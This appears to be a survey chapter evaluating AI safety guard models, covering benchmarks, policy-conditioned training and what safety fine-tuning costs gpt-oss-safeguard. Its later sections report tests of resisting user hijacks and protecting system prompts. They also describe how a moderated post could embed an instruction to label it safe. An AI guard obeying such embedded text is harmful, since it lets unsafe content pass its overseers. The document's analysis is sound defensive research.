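Harsh and colleagues, who ranked guards by recall, argue that high precision cannot make up for missing most unsafe content. They also consider the extra false alarms from Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label justified because the label helps catch more unsafe content. The argument is strong for harms such as child sexual exploitation, where one miss can be very serious. But a model can also raise its recall by flagging indiscriminately. Ranked by recall alone, Llama-3.1-8B would come second among the six main general models in *Safety-Flag*, even though it flagged 85% of harmless items.

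Hu's cost formula makes the trade-off explicit:

cost per item = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Take Hu's figures for WildGuard, which misses fewer harmful items, and Llama Guard 3, which raises fewer false alarms. If half of all items are harmful, WildGuard is the better choice whenever λ is above about 0.35, so almost anyone would prefer it. If 3% are harmful, WildGuard is better only when λ is above about 11. For λ below about 2.4, switching off both guards would be cheaper still. A preference for recall that seems obvious on a balanced benchmark therefore needs a much stronger justification on live traffic.

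The best balance also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag blocks a user's message, each false alarm does immediate harm. If it only triggers a second check, high recall matters more, because the second check can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed violations. In the base-rate example above, suppose a slower model checks all 725 flagged items, confirms 90% of the violations and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless items. That would leave 216 true flags and about 24 false ones, raising precision from 33% to 90% but lowering overall recall from 80% to 72%. Real systems will probably gain less, since the two models may well make errors on the same items.

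If people do the second check, their capacity limits the number of false alarms. A team that can review 300 of the 10,000 items can handle 60 false alarms alongside the 240 true flags, a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

An overall limit on false alarms can still leave a few groups of users with most of them. One harmless sentence in *Safety-Flag* describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing, and both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it. Hu does not report error rates by group, so the benchmark can't show how common such mistakes are. An operator would need to measure false alarms separately on harmless posts by and about the groups most likely to be affected.

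## Tests that change the policy and keep the content

A model can match a benchmark's labels without using the policy in its prompt, because it has already learned in training what harmful text usually looks like. A tester can check whether the model uses the policy by giving it the same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts.

The chatbot's advice to take amoxicillin for a sinus infection, discussed earlier, makes a simple pair. It is unsafe under the default "medicine" category in *YuFeng-XGuard*, but the paper also gives a narrower sample rule, which covers only text that encourages people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels. The chatbot does not mention where to buy the drug, so under this rule its advice is safe. A model's two verdicts can combine in four ways:

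| Default rule | Narrower rule | Correct verdicts | Pair correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | 2 | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 | No |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | No |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0 | No |

When the same content is paired with two policies that require opposite verdicts, a model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets half of the verdicts right but no complete pairs. Flipping a coin for each verdict would get a quarter of the pairs right, so a score below 25% means that the model's two answers are correlated. Testers also need pairs in which both policies require the same verdict, to catch models that change their answer whenever the wording of the policy changes.

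### Training a guard to use the policy

Each text in an ordinary safety dataset has one label, so a model can learn to recognise harmful text and ignore the rules. Developers of policy-conditioned guards remove this shortcut by labelling the same text differently under different rules.

For Shieldstral, Mistral AI turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. A dataset with violence labels yields questions about whether a text promotes violence, and a dataset of refusals yields questions about whether the assistant refused. An instruction with each question sets the strictness, which is high for attacks on chatbots, moderate for hate speech and low for response quality. Datasets whose annotators differed in strictness can then share one training set with less contradiction. This conversion produced 45.2 million text examples. A language model produced another 4.4 million by rewriting safe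 texts so that each broke one rule but not a neighbouring one, and writing a question about each rule. The arson text mentioned earlier is one of these. Such examples give little practice with definitions and exceptions, because a one-sentence question has little room for them.

YuFeng-XGuard's training changes the rules. A general model, such as Qwen3-32B, receives a text with its existing label and writes rules that add a category, widen one or narrow one. Its instructions specify whether the new rules should keep the original verdict or reverse it. The model then judges the text again, given only the text and the new rules. The developers added this second pass because a model that writes a rule and a verdict together may produce a spurious justification for a badly written rule. Another model checks the result, and the developers discard examples where the two disagree.

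An operator can use the same mechanism after training by adding a block of rules to the prompt. Each new category needs a single-letter code so that the guard can still output its verdict, with a probability, in one token.

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, with more kinds of change, for Ant Group's text and image guard. The researchers edit the policy to add exemptions, require evidence of intent, move a rule's boundary or change which rule has priority, and they recompute the label after each edit. They also vary how they present the policy, showing the guard the whole taxonomy, a few rules, a single irrelevant rule or a list of titles, so that it can't rely on the usual order or names of the categories.

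SingGuard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" first and can then check the rules one by one before giving a final verdict. After ordinary fine-tuning, the written reasoning could merely justify the first word. Bai and colleagues added a reinforcement learning stage in which 80% of the reward depends on the final verdict and 20% on naming the right rule. They excluded the first word from the updates so that the later reasoning could overturn it more easily.

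People played a larger part in writing the policies for CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter guard from the company Zentropi. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. They then made four versions of each policy, ranging from highly permissive to extremely strict. For some areas they also removed individual definitions, such as one protected group from a hate speech policy, which brought the total to about 15 to 25 policies for each of those areas. The same texts appear under all of an area's policies with contradictory labels, so a model that learned one general standard would often be wrong.

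This method depends on each policy having a clear answer for each text. To find unclear wording, the team used a language model to rephrase each policy. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labeled the same texts under both versions. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, then revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

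The procedure is a useful check on wording but is weaker at detecting vagueness. A rule against "offensive" content could pass if SafetyKit interpreted the word the same way both times, even if people would disagree about it. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their standard as agreement between human readers, but the procedure mostly measures one tool's consistency.

### How trained guards handle changed rules

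SingGuard's test has 2,000 examples, 500 for each combination of original label and label under the supplied rules. The table gives accuracy for two of SingGuard's modes and three general models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Unsafe, stays unsafe | Safe, stays safe | Unsafe becomes safe | Safe becomes unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.4% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 38.0% | 64.7% |
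| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.2% | 95.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 64.8% | 93.2% | 73.6% | 51.8% | 70.9% |
| SingGuard, no reasoning | 76.4% | 89.2% | 68.0% | 54.2% | 72.0% |
| SingGuard, reasoning | 75.8% | 91.6% | 72.2% | 57.0% | 74.2% |

All three general models beat SingGuard when the new rules make unsafe content acceptable. They also flag less content overall, so this is weak evidence that safety training makes a guard keep applying its old rules. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly passes 84% of the items that should pass but flags only 45% of those it should flag. SingGuard with reasoning scores 82% and 66%. Its training mostly improved its ability to enforce new restrictions, and made it slightly less likely to pass acceptable content.

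Accuracy is still modest when a policy change alters the correct label. SingGuard with reasoning averages 65% over the two columns in which the label changes, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning averages 63%. Bai and colleagues report accuracy separately for each kind of change, not for complete pairs, so it is unclear how often a model classifies the same item correctly under two opposing policies.

Alibaba tested YuFeng-XGuard on new rules for an online shop and on existing categories that the prompt widened or narrowed. The table gives F1.

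| Model | New shop rules | Changed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.91 | 0.75 |

YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the best general model, which is four times its size and has to reason before each verdict. The shop test is the easier of the two, since a model only has to add a rule to what it already does. On changed categories, no model's precision exceeds 0.65. Qwen3-32B without reasoning has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.50, and gpt-oss-safeguard's scores are almost the same. If half of the items are violations, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67, which is no worse than either model's.

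Shieldstral's own test instead keeps the question and changes the content. For example, it asks whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, first about a text that does and then about one that describes a kidnapping. This tests whether the guard can tell one harm from another, which it must do to follow a policy, but the guard never has to change its verdict on the same text. Shieldstral scores an F1 of 0.913 on this test, compared with 0.941 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is several times larger and reasons before answering.

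On Shieldstral's separate validation set, the base model answered "no" to every question and was right 37.8% of the time, so the correct answer to the other 62.2% was "yes". A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have an F1 of 0.77. After training on public data alone, the guard scored below this baseline, at 0.61. It answered "yes" too rarely, although its precision of 0.91 shows that it could distinguish the categories to some extent. Adding the generated examples raised F1 to 0.84, and the final mixture of models reached 0.89.

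Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy versions kept out of training. CoPE had a higher F1 than GPT-4o on hate speech (0.91 against 0.87), toxicity (0.90 against 0.75), sexual content (0.89 against 0.82) and harassment (0.73 against 0.30), and the same F1 on self-harm (0.88). GPT-4o flagged only 17% of the harassment violations but made no false alarms, so it may have applied the policy more narrowly than the people who decided the labels.

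These are strong results for a model that outputs a single token. However, the held-out policies closely resemble the training policies, and the same team labelled both sets with the same tool. CoPE's advantage almost disappears on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset, where CoPE and GPT-4o both score 0.84, Llama Guard 3 scores 0.83 and ShieldGemma scores 0.82. Ethos applies a single standard, so it can't show whether CoPE adapts to new policies better than the others. But the small gap suggests that CoPE's large lead over fixed guards on the team's own data is partly due to the test data resembling its training data.

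### Separating intent from instructions

The clearest use of paired scoring is in tests of general models. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin apply three narrow criteria to the same texts. The appearance criterion covers severe or prominent offensive wording, the intention criterion covers the author's harmful aims, and the demonstration criterion covers usable instructions or details that a reader could imitate.

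Existing datasets lack separate labels for these criteria, so the team had GPT-4.1 score six features of each text from 0 to 10 without seeing the criteria. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. If w is offensive wording, h is how far the text concerns harm, e is endorsement, n is neutrality, s is practical steps and d is vivid detail, a text is unsafe when:

- appearance: w > 2
- intention: h > 3, e > 3 and e − n > 2
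- demonstration: h > 3, and either s > 4 or d > 4

One ToxicChat message asks how to kill a person and get away with it. If it scores 9 for harm, 7 for endorsement, 1 for neutrality and 0 for steps and detail, it is unsafe under the intention criterion, because its endorsement score exceeds its neutrality score by more than 2. It is safe under the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B flagged the message as unsafe under both criteria.

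Such mistakes were common. The table shows how often each model got both verdicts right when the intention and demonstration criteria required different ones.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

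On ToxicChat, all four models did worse than chance at separating a harmful aim from harmful instructions, but they agreed with the dataset's original labels on 90% to 94% of items. An operator who relied on the ordinary benchmark would have no warning of this failure.

The models' verdicts depended at least partly on the criteria. When appearance and demonstration required different verdicts, GPT-5.2 got between 58% and 86% of pairs right. Part of that success may come from a tendency to flag almost any rude word under the appearance criterion. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, Gemini got 81% of these pairs right, but only 40% of the pairs for which both criteria required the same verdict. A model that flags everything for appearance and nothing for demonstration would do well on pairs that require different verdicts and badly on pairs that require the same one.

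Errors in the derived labels could explain some of the low scores, but probably not most. Five people with research backgrounds in language processing labelled 200 of the texts under each criterion. Their majority verdict matched the derived label in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. If the disagreements were independent, both derived labels would match the majority verdict in about 82% of intention–demonstration pairs, far above any score in the table. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and deliberately included many difficult pairs.

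Some individual labels are also debatable. Another ToxicChat user asks which piracy sites to avoid, and the study classes the question as harmless under both criteria. A moderator might flag it for intent, because asking which sites to avoid is a common trick for getting a list of them. The criterion does not specify whether to read the message literally.

### Several harms at once, and permission to insult

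The Generalized Moderation Policy benchmark (Dong, She and colleagues, *GMP*, 2026) tests more than 20 general models on two tasks. Three language models labelled the texts, and people decided cases where all three disagreed.

In one task, models must identify every violation in each of 1,400 texts. About 81% of the 980 unsafe texts contain more than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels, but 0.54 on macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight. The scores differ because models handle common categories, such as insults, better than rare ones. This is a weakness for a platform that must send drug content and racism to different teams, although the task has few examples of some categories, such as drug abuse (34) and age discrimination (38). A model that misses the second violation in a text may still correctly decide to remove the text.

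The other task places 2,000 texts under four short sets of rules, one each for comments on live news, chat during video game tournaments, product reviews and a programming forum. Anything the rules do not forbid is acceptable. The rules for product reviews forbid all insults, whereas those for tournament chat forbid insults about gender but allow most others. Calling another user an idiot is therefore a violation in a product review but acceptable in tournament chat, which may conflict with a model's safety training.

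GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the tournament rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model reacted to offensive words instead of applying the permission. That is plausible, but precision also falls when fewer items are violations, and ungendered insults are the most common label in this part of the dataset. For a model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, precision would fall from 0.71 to 0.50 if violations fell from 45% of items to 25%. False-positive rates, or paired scores for the same comment, would distinguish between these explanations.

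DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that labelled the data and were also tested on it, so they may have benefited from agreeing with their own labels. The team also left out models that refused too often or failed to produce the required format, so the benchmark understates how often general models fail in these ways when used as moderators.

Reasoning had mixed effects. Dong and colleagues conclude that it can harm strict rule-following, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 both got worse at listing several violations when reasoning was switched on. On the changing rules, however, reasoning raised DeepSeek's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65, while GLM's fell from 0.57 to 0.55. DeepSeek also took about seven times as long with reasoning. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised average F1 on the changing rules by 0.03 across six models. The largest gain was 0.07, on the programming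 forum's rules.

### Rules, earlier decisions and permitted answers

Human moderators rely on precedents as well as written rules. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tried to measure how much each contributes. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text and return a choice from a list, a probability or a score. In practice, Jev is available through a paid or remote service, while Laya is open source.

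The tests used two sets of real rules. PluRule pairs a Reddit comment that broke a community's rule with one that did not. HateModerate contains sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy.

The models had to name the broken rule or answer that no rule was broken. Depending on the condition, they received the written rules, the five most similar earlier decisions, or both. The list of permitted answers contained either every rule or only the rules that appeared in the earlier decisions. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

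| Information supplied | Permitted answers | Jev, PluRule | Laya, PluRule | Jev, HateModerate | Laya, HateModerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | All rules | 48.4 | 35.8 | 29.4 | 6.2 |
| Rules and decisions | All rules | 53.6 | 37.1 | 51.6 | 15.5 |
| Decisions | Rules in those decisions | 58.3 | 47.3 | 50.9 | 22.6 |
| Rules and decisions | Rules in those decisions | 58.2 | 49.3 | 50.8 | 22.6 |

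When the list included every rule, adding earlier decisions raised Jev's score by 5 points on PluRule and 22 on HateModerate. With the shorter list held fixed, adding written rules to the decisions made almost no difference. In another condition, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of Facebook's policies with arbitrary codes, and Jev scored slightly higher, at 52.5%. Jev could evidently do much of the task by matching a sentence to similar cases, without knowing the rule's name.

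The shorter list inflates the PluRule scores. Half of the comments break no rule, so a program that always answered "no violation" would score 50%. With decisions alone, Jev correctly cleared 90% of the acceptable comments but named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations. With the rules, the decisions and the full list, it named the right rule for 43.9% of the violations, though its overall score was lower. GPT-5.2 reached 57.7% at best, so PluRule is difficult for a strong general model too.

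Jev's confidence was somewhat useful for deciding which cases to send to people. In the PluRule condition with rules, decisions and the full list, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 on 41% of comments, and its accuracy on those was 68%. That is higher than its overall accuracy of 54% but too low for automatic removal. Laya reported confidence that high on only 4% of comments.

### Whether reading a policy is a general capability

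Applying a policy appears to require understanding definitions, noticing exceptions and following instructions, as any other reading task does. If so, a better general model should apply policies better, even without safety training. The results for Qwen3 support this. The 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored highest on both YuFeng-XGuard tests, and reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on changed categories from 0.07 to 0.71. Reasoning adds no safety training, so the smaller model must already have had much of the ability.

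Small guards also suggest that policy reading is harder to fit into a small model than recognising familiar harms, although this evidence comes from choices about particular products. Before Bai and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter SingGuard to imitate the 8-billion-parameter version, it lagged most on new rules, exemptions and other cases that needed reasoning. Alibaba left supplied policies out of the 0.6-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard.

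*Shieldstral* offers more direct but weaker evidence. It mixed 10% of a general instruction-following model into the guard's weights. This raised F1 on the validation set from 0.61 to 0.65 for the version trained on public data, but only from 0.844 to 0.846 for the version also trained on generated examples, which had given it more practice with fine distinctions.

Specialised training can also replace much of the reasoning. SingGuard without reasoning averaged 72.0% on changed rules, slightly above Qwen3-32B with reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard came within 0.01 of Qwen3-8B with reasoning on the shop rules and beat it on changed categories. CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters and answers in one token, equalled or beat GPT-4o on its developers' tests. An operator with short, clear rules on familiar subjects may therefore not need a very large model or a long chain of reasoning.

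Policy reading still depends partly on general ability, because all of these guards started as general models that could already interpret text. Most likely, pretraining supplies the understanding, and training on contradictory labels gets the model to use it quickly and consistently. The tests also favour the trained guards, because their developers usually made the test rules in much the same way as the training rules. A guard could learn the style of those rules without getting better at reading a policy written by someone else.

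General ability also does not guarantee accurate classification. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer versions, can explain the difference between wanting to hurt someone and giving instructions for it, but they often failed to apply it when classifying. Extra reasoning does not reliably fix such errors, since it improved Nemotron 3.5's results with some supplied policies and worsened them with others.

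### Long policies and vague rules

The policies in these tests are much shorter than those of large platforms. Shieldstral receives one question, SingGuard's test supplies two to five rules, and each rule set in the Generalized Moderation Policy benchmark forbids four or five kinds of behaviour. Meta's policy has 26,298 words. A moderator applying it has to find the relevant passage, check for exceptions elsewhere and decide which rule takes priority. A model could do well on all the short tests and still fail at these tasks.

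Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a successor to CoPE for criteria that run to many paragraphs or pages. The new model scored 0.766 on the company's own test of how well models follow supplied policies, up from 0.634 for Zentropi's previous text model. The improvement is encouraging, but a single average can't show whether accuracy holds up as a policy gets longer. The new model also answers questions about several policies in one pass. This is difficult because the verdict on one policy can influence the verdict on another, and Zentropi still suggests checking low-confidence decisions separately before taking sensitive action.

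Vague rules are harder to test because content may have no single correct label under them. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded rules that required judging an author's intentions or whether a claim was true. This gave CoPE a consistent target, but platforms need such rules for threats, fraud and misinformation. The SingGuard and YuFeng-XGuard papers both warn that the guards may be unreliable when rules are ambiguous or contradict each other, and both training pipelines discard examples on which the checking models disagree.

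Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept some ambiguity in their criteria because real policies require interpretation. Any two annotators agreed on about 70% of texts under the appearance criterion and 71% under the intention criterion. At that level of agreement, a verdict that differs from the label may be a reasonable reading of the rule. A test of vague policies would need several human verdicts for each text, so that the tester could compare how much a model disagrees with people to how much people disagree with one another.

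## Comparing a safety model with the general model it came from

Training a general language model to be a guard model changes its weights, which also store its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, its command of languages such as Swahili and its ability to follow instructions. Safety training can therefore damage abilities unrelated to safety. Running the same tests on the general model and the guard measures this damage directly. Comparing the guard with some other general model can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the two may have differed before that training began. OpenAI has published a before-and-after comparison for gpt-oss-safeguard, but few other developers have done the same.

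### How training on one task damages others

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model labelled examples and adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more probable. For content x and a correct answer with tokens y_1 to y_n, the training minimises the loss

L_guard = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

If the answer is the single token "unsafe", the sum has one term. The formula does not depend on whether the model can still write code or answer a history question.

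Each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers this loss. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the effect on another task is approximately

change in L_other ≈ −η (∇L_other · ∇L_guard)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, safety training also improves the other task. If they point in opposing directions, the other task gets worse, and the training loss contains nothing to correct the damage.

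Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities. According to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), it usually appears in language models as a loss of general knowledge and reasoning after training on a narrow dataset.

A lower score does not always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies, including one that attributed most of the decline to weaker instruction following and another that concluded that fine-tuning had skewed the model's inference about which task it faced, without erasing the underlying ability. A guard that replied "safe" when asked the date of the French Revolution might be such a case, since the date could still be in its weights.

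### Forgetting depends on the training settings

The most useful recent evidence comes from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on chemistry questions, tool use and American bar exam questions in separate runs. After each run they measured two differences from the original model:

gain = new-task accuracy after training − new-task accuracy before

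retention = average accuracy on earlier abilities after training − the same average before

The earlier abilities covered nine areas, including code, mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and refusing harmful requests. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, and negative retention means forgetting.

| New task | How the team chose the settings | Gain | Loss on earlier abilities |
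|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Highest sum of gain and retention | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Highest new-task score | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Bar exam | Highest sum of gain and retention | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | Highest gain with a loss of at most 2 points | 7.3 | At most 2 |

In chemistry, the last 2 points of gain came with a 7-point loss elsewhere, most of which a lower learning rate avoided. On the bar exam, giving up a little of the gain did not prevent a similarly large loss. A developer who picks the version of a guard model with the best safety score may therefore accept substantial forgetting without knowing it. None of the three tasks was safety classification, so the study can't show which of them a guard model's training resembles.

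Most of the losses were on tests that required the model to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or a response to a harmful request. Scores on tests with fixed answer options, including the general knowledge test MMLU, were comparatively stable. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or has difficulty expressing it.

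The training method may also affect how much a model forgets. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones, so the training text stays closer to what the model would already write. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same level of new-task performance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original internal circuits but was slower to teach the new task.

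Joshi and colleagues dispute that learning from a model's own answers is what prevents forgetting. With better settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in one of the cases they re-ran. In chemistry and tool use, it also came close to a method that trains on the model's own answers. It did not come close on the bar exam, where that method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4.

This dispute bears on gpt-oss-safeguard because OpenAI began training its internal version, Safety Reasoner, with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for matching human experts' policy judgements. OpenAI describes the open models as implementing the same approach, but it does not publish their learning rates or training data. If they lost little general capability, the cause could be the training method, the settings or the mix of examples.

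### Classification before and after

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares each of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models with the gpt-oss model of the same size. The larger safeguard model has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, according to OpenAI's model card. The smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. The table gives the classification results in percent, with two other OpenAI models for reference.

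| Model | Accuracy under several policies | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The scores in the first column look low because each prompt contains several policies, and the model gets credit only if its verdict is right under all of them. If a prompt has seven policies and a model is right 90% of the time on each, with independent errors, it gets all seven right in 0.9^7, or 48%, of cases. A score of 46.3% is therefore compatible with fairly good judgement on single policies.

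Strict scoring also magnifies improvements. If there were seven policies and errors on them were independent, a rise in the strict score from 32.5% to 46.3% would correspond to a rise in accuracy on each policy from 85% to 90%. With three policies, accuracy on each would rise from 69% to 77%. These figures are only illustrations, because OpenAI does not state how many policies it used and errors tend to cluster on difficult texts.

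Gains on the two public datasets are smaller, at about 2.5 points for the larger model and 4 for the smaller one. OpenAI supplied both the policies and the labels for the internal test, so part of the larger gain there may come from training on the way OpenAI writes and applies its rules.

Before safety training, the two general models had almost the same accuracy under several policies, although the larger one answered 16.8% of the questions correctly in SimpleQA, a factual quiz, compared with 6.7% for the smaller one. This suggests that extra factual knowledge helped little in applying the policies. The strong result for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced, is harder to interpret. It may reflect greater general ability or direct training on OpenAI's safety policies, which the company says its main reasoning models now receive.

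### Knowledge and bias

OpenAI found little change in most tests of knowledge. All figures in the table are percentages. "Wrong" is the share of questions the model answered incorrectly, so lower is better in those rows.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU, low effort | 74.1 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| MMMLU, medium effort | 79.3 | 79.9 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
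| MMMLU, high effort | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| SimpleQA, correct | 16.8 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2 | 82.2 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| PersonQA, correct | 29.8 | 29.7 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| PersonQA, wrong | 49.1 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 87 | 93 | 79 | 91 |
| BBQ, clear questions | 90 | 95 | 89 | 93 |

At high reasoning effort, the larger guard scored lower than gpt-oss-120b in 12 of the 14 MMMLU languages. The drop was at most 0.7 points except in Yoruba, where the score fell from 62.4 to 60.2. The smaller guard scored higher than the general model it came from in all 14 languages.

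At low effort, both guards did clearly better than the models they came from. In Swahili, the smaller guard scored 55.5, compared with 46.2 for its original model. The guards may simply reason for longer at the "low" setting, though OpenAI does not report the length of their answers. Safety training seems unlikely to have taught them Swahili or school subjects.

The clearest loss of knowledge is on SimpleQA, where the larger guard answered 14.2% of questions correctly, compared with 16.8% for the general model it came from. The test has about 4,000 questions, so the guard gave roughly 100 fewer correct answers, too many to put down to chance. It also left fewer questions unanswered, 3.6% compared with 5.0%, and so made more mistakes. OpenAI describes the results on both quizzes as generally on par, which is fair for three of the four comparisons but not for this relative drop of 15%. The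 loss may matter little in the guard's intended use, since a guard rarely has to recall obscure facts without help.

BBQ measures social bias in question answering. Its ambiguous questions leave out a fact needed to answer them, so a model that picks one of the people described is relying on a stereotype. Its clear questions include that fact. Both guards improved on both types. Safety training may have helped because policy labelling also rewards a model for basing its decision on the given text, although OpenAI did not test this explanation.

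### Keeping to higher-priority instructions

For the gpt-oss models, instructions in the system message outrank those from the developer, which outrank those from the user. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models break a higher-ranking instruction, such as an order never to write "access granted" or never to reveal a password. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. In its own table, OpenAI labels the last column of the phrase and password results as the 120b guard, but the column's position indicates that it is the 20b guard.

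| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Resisting a hijack by the user | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| Withholding a phrase, system message | 91.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Withholding a phrase, developer message | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |
| Protecting a password, system message | 96.5 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
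| Protecting a password, developer message | 100.0 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

The smaller model got worse on all six tests, and its average fell from 81% to 72%. The larger one got worse on four, but its average fell only from 90% to 88% because it became much better at keeping the system message secret. Both models declined even though OpenAI had trained the guards on examples of conflicting messages. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the declines.

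OpenAI considers this skill less important in a guard, since end users should not talk to the model directly. But the content under review goes into the user message, so anyone who posts on the platform can include an instruction to label the post safe. The tests do not measure how often such an instruction would change the verdict, but the results are a reason for operators to check.

### Unsafe answers in conversation

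OpenAI also tested the guard models as chatbots. On the harder test set, which resembles real conversations, both guards produced unsafe answers more often than the original models in 9 of the 11 categories, even though they had been trained to recognise harmful requests. The average share of acceptable answers fell from 88% to 85% for the larger model and from 85% to 83% for the smaller one.

Some categories changed much more. In conversations about self-harm intent, the larger model's unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. For violent wrongdoing, the smaller model's rose from 25.6% to 34.3%. Results improved in a few categories, such as sexual content involving minors for the smaller model. OpenAI does not give the number of conversations in each category, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

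Almost every score differed by at most 3 points on an older and easier set. The larger guard did as well as gpt-oss-120b or slightly better against jailbreaks in all four groups, while the smaller one did worse by 1 to 4 points.

Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are evidently separate skills, and training can improve the first while weakening the second. Weaker refusal matters little in a model that only outputs labels, but it is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to use the guards for classifying content and the original gpt-oss models for chat. OpenAI ran these tests because anyone can download the guards and use them as chatbots despite this advice.

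A safety model that keeps its conversational ability can also fail by answering a request instead of classifying it, which a model that outputs only scores cannot do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that two of ten guard models answered some of the requests they were meant to classify.

### Abilities that OpenAI did not test

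The comparison leaves out coding, mathematical problem solving, long tasks that use tools, long documents and writing. It also has no general test of instruction following, such as asking for a list of exactly five items in a given format. Joshi and colleagues found some of the largest losses in code, mathematics and instruction following.

The stable MMMLU scores are weak evidence about these abilities. MMMLU is a multiple-choice test, and scores on tests with fixed options held up best in those experiments. OpenAI's version was somewhat more demanding because the model had to write out its reasoning and state an answer that a program could extract. Still, a model can answer multiple-choice questions about computer science without being able to write a working program.

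In OpenAI's results, much as in the forgetting experiments, knowledge changed little while scores fell on several tests of how the model behaves in conversation. How much gpt-oss-safeguard-120b forgot therefore depends on the test. It lost 0.4 points on high-effort MMMLU but 12 points on a test of withholding a phrase at the developer's request.

### Independent tests of the same models

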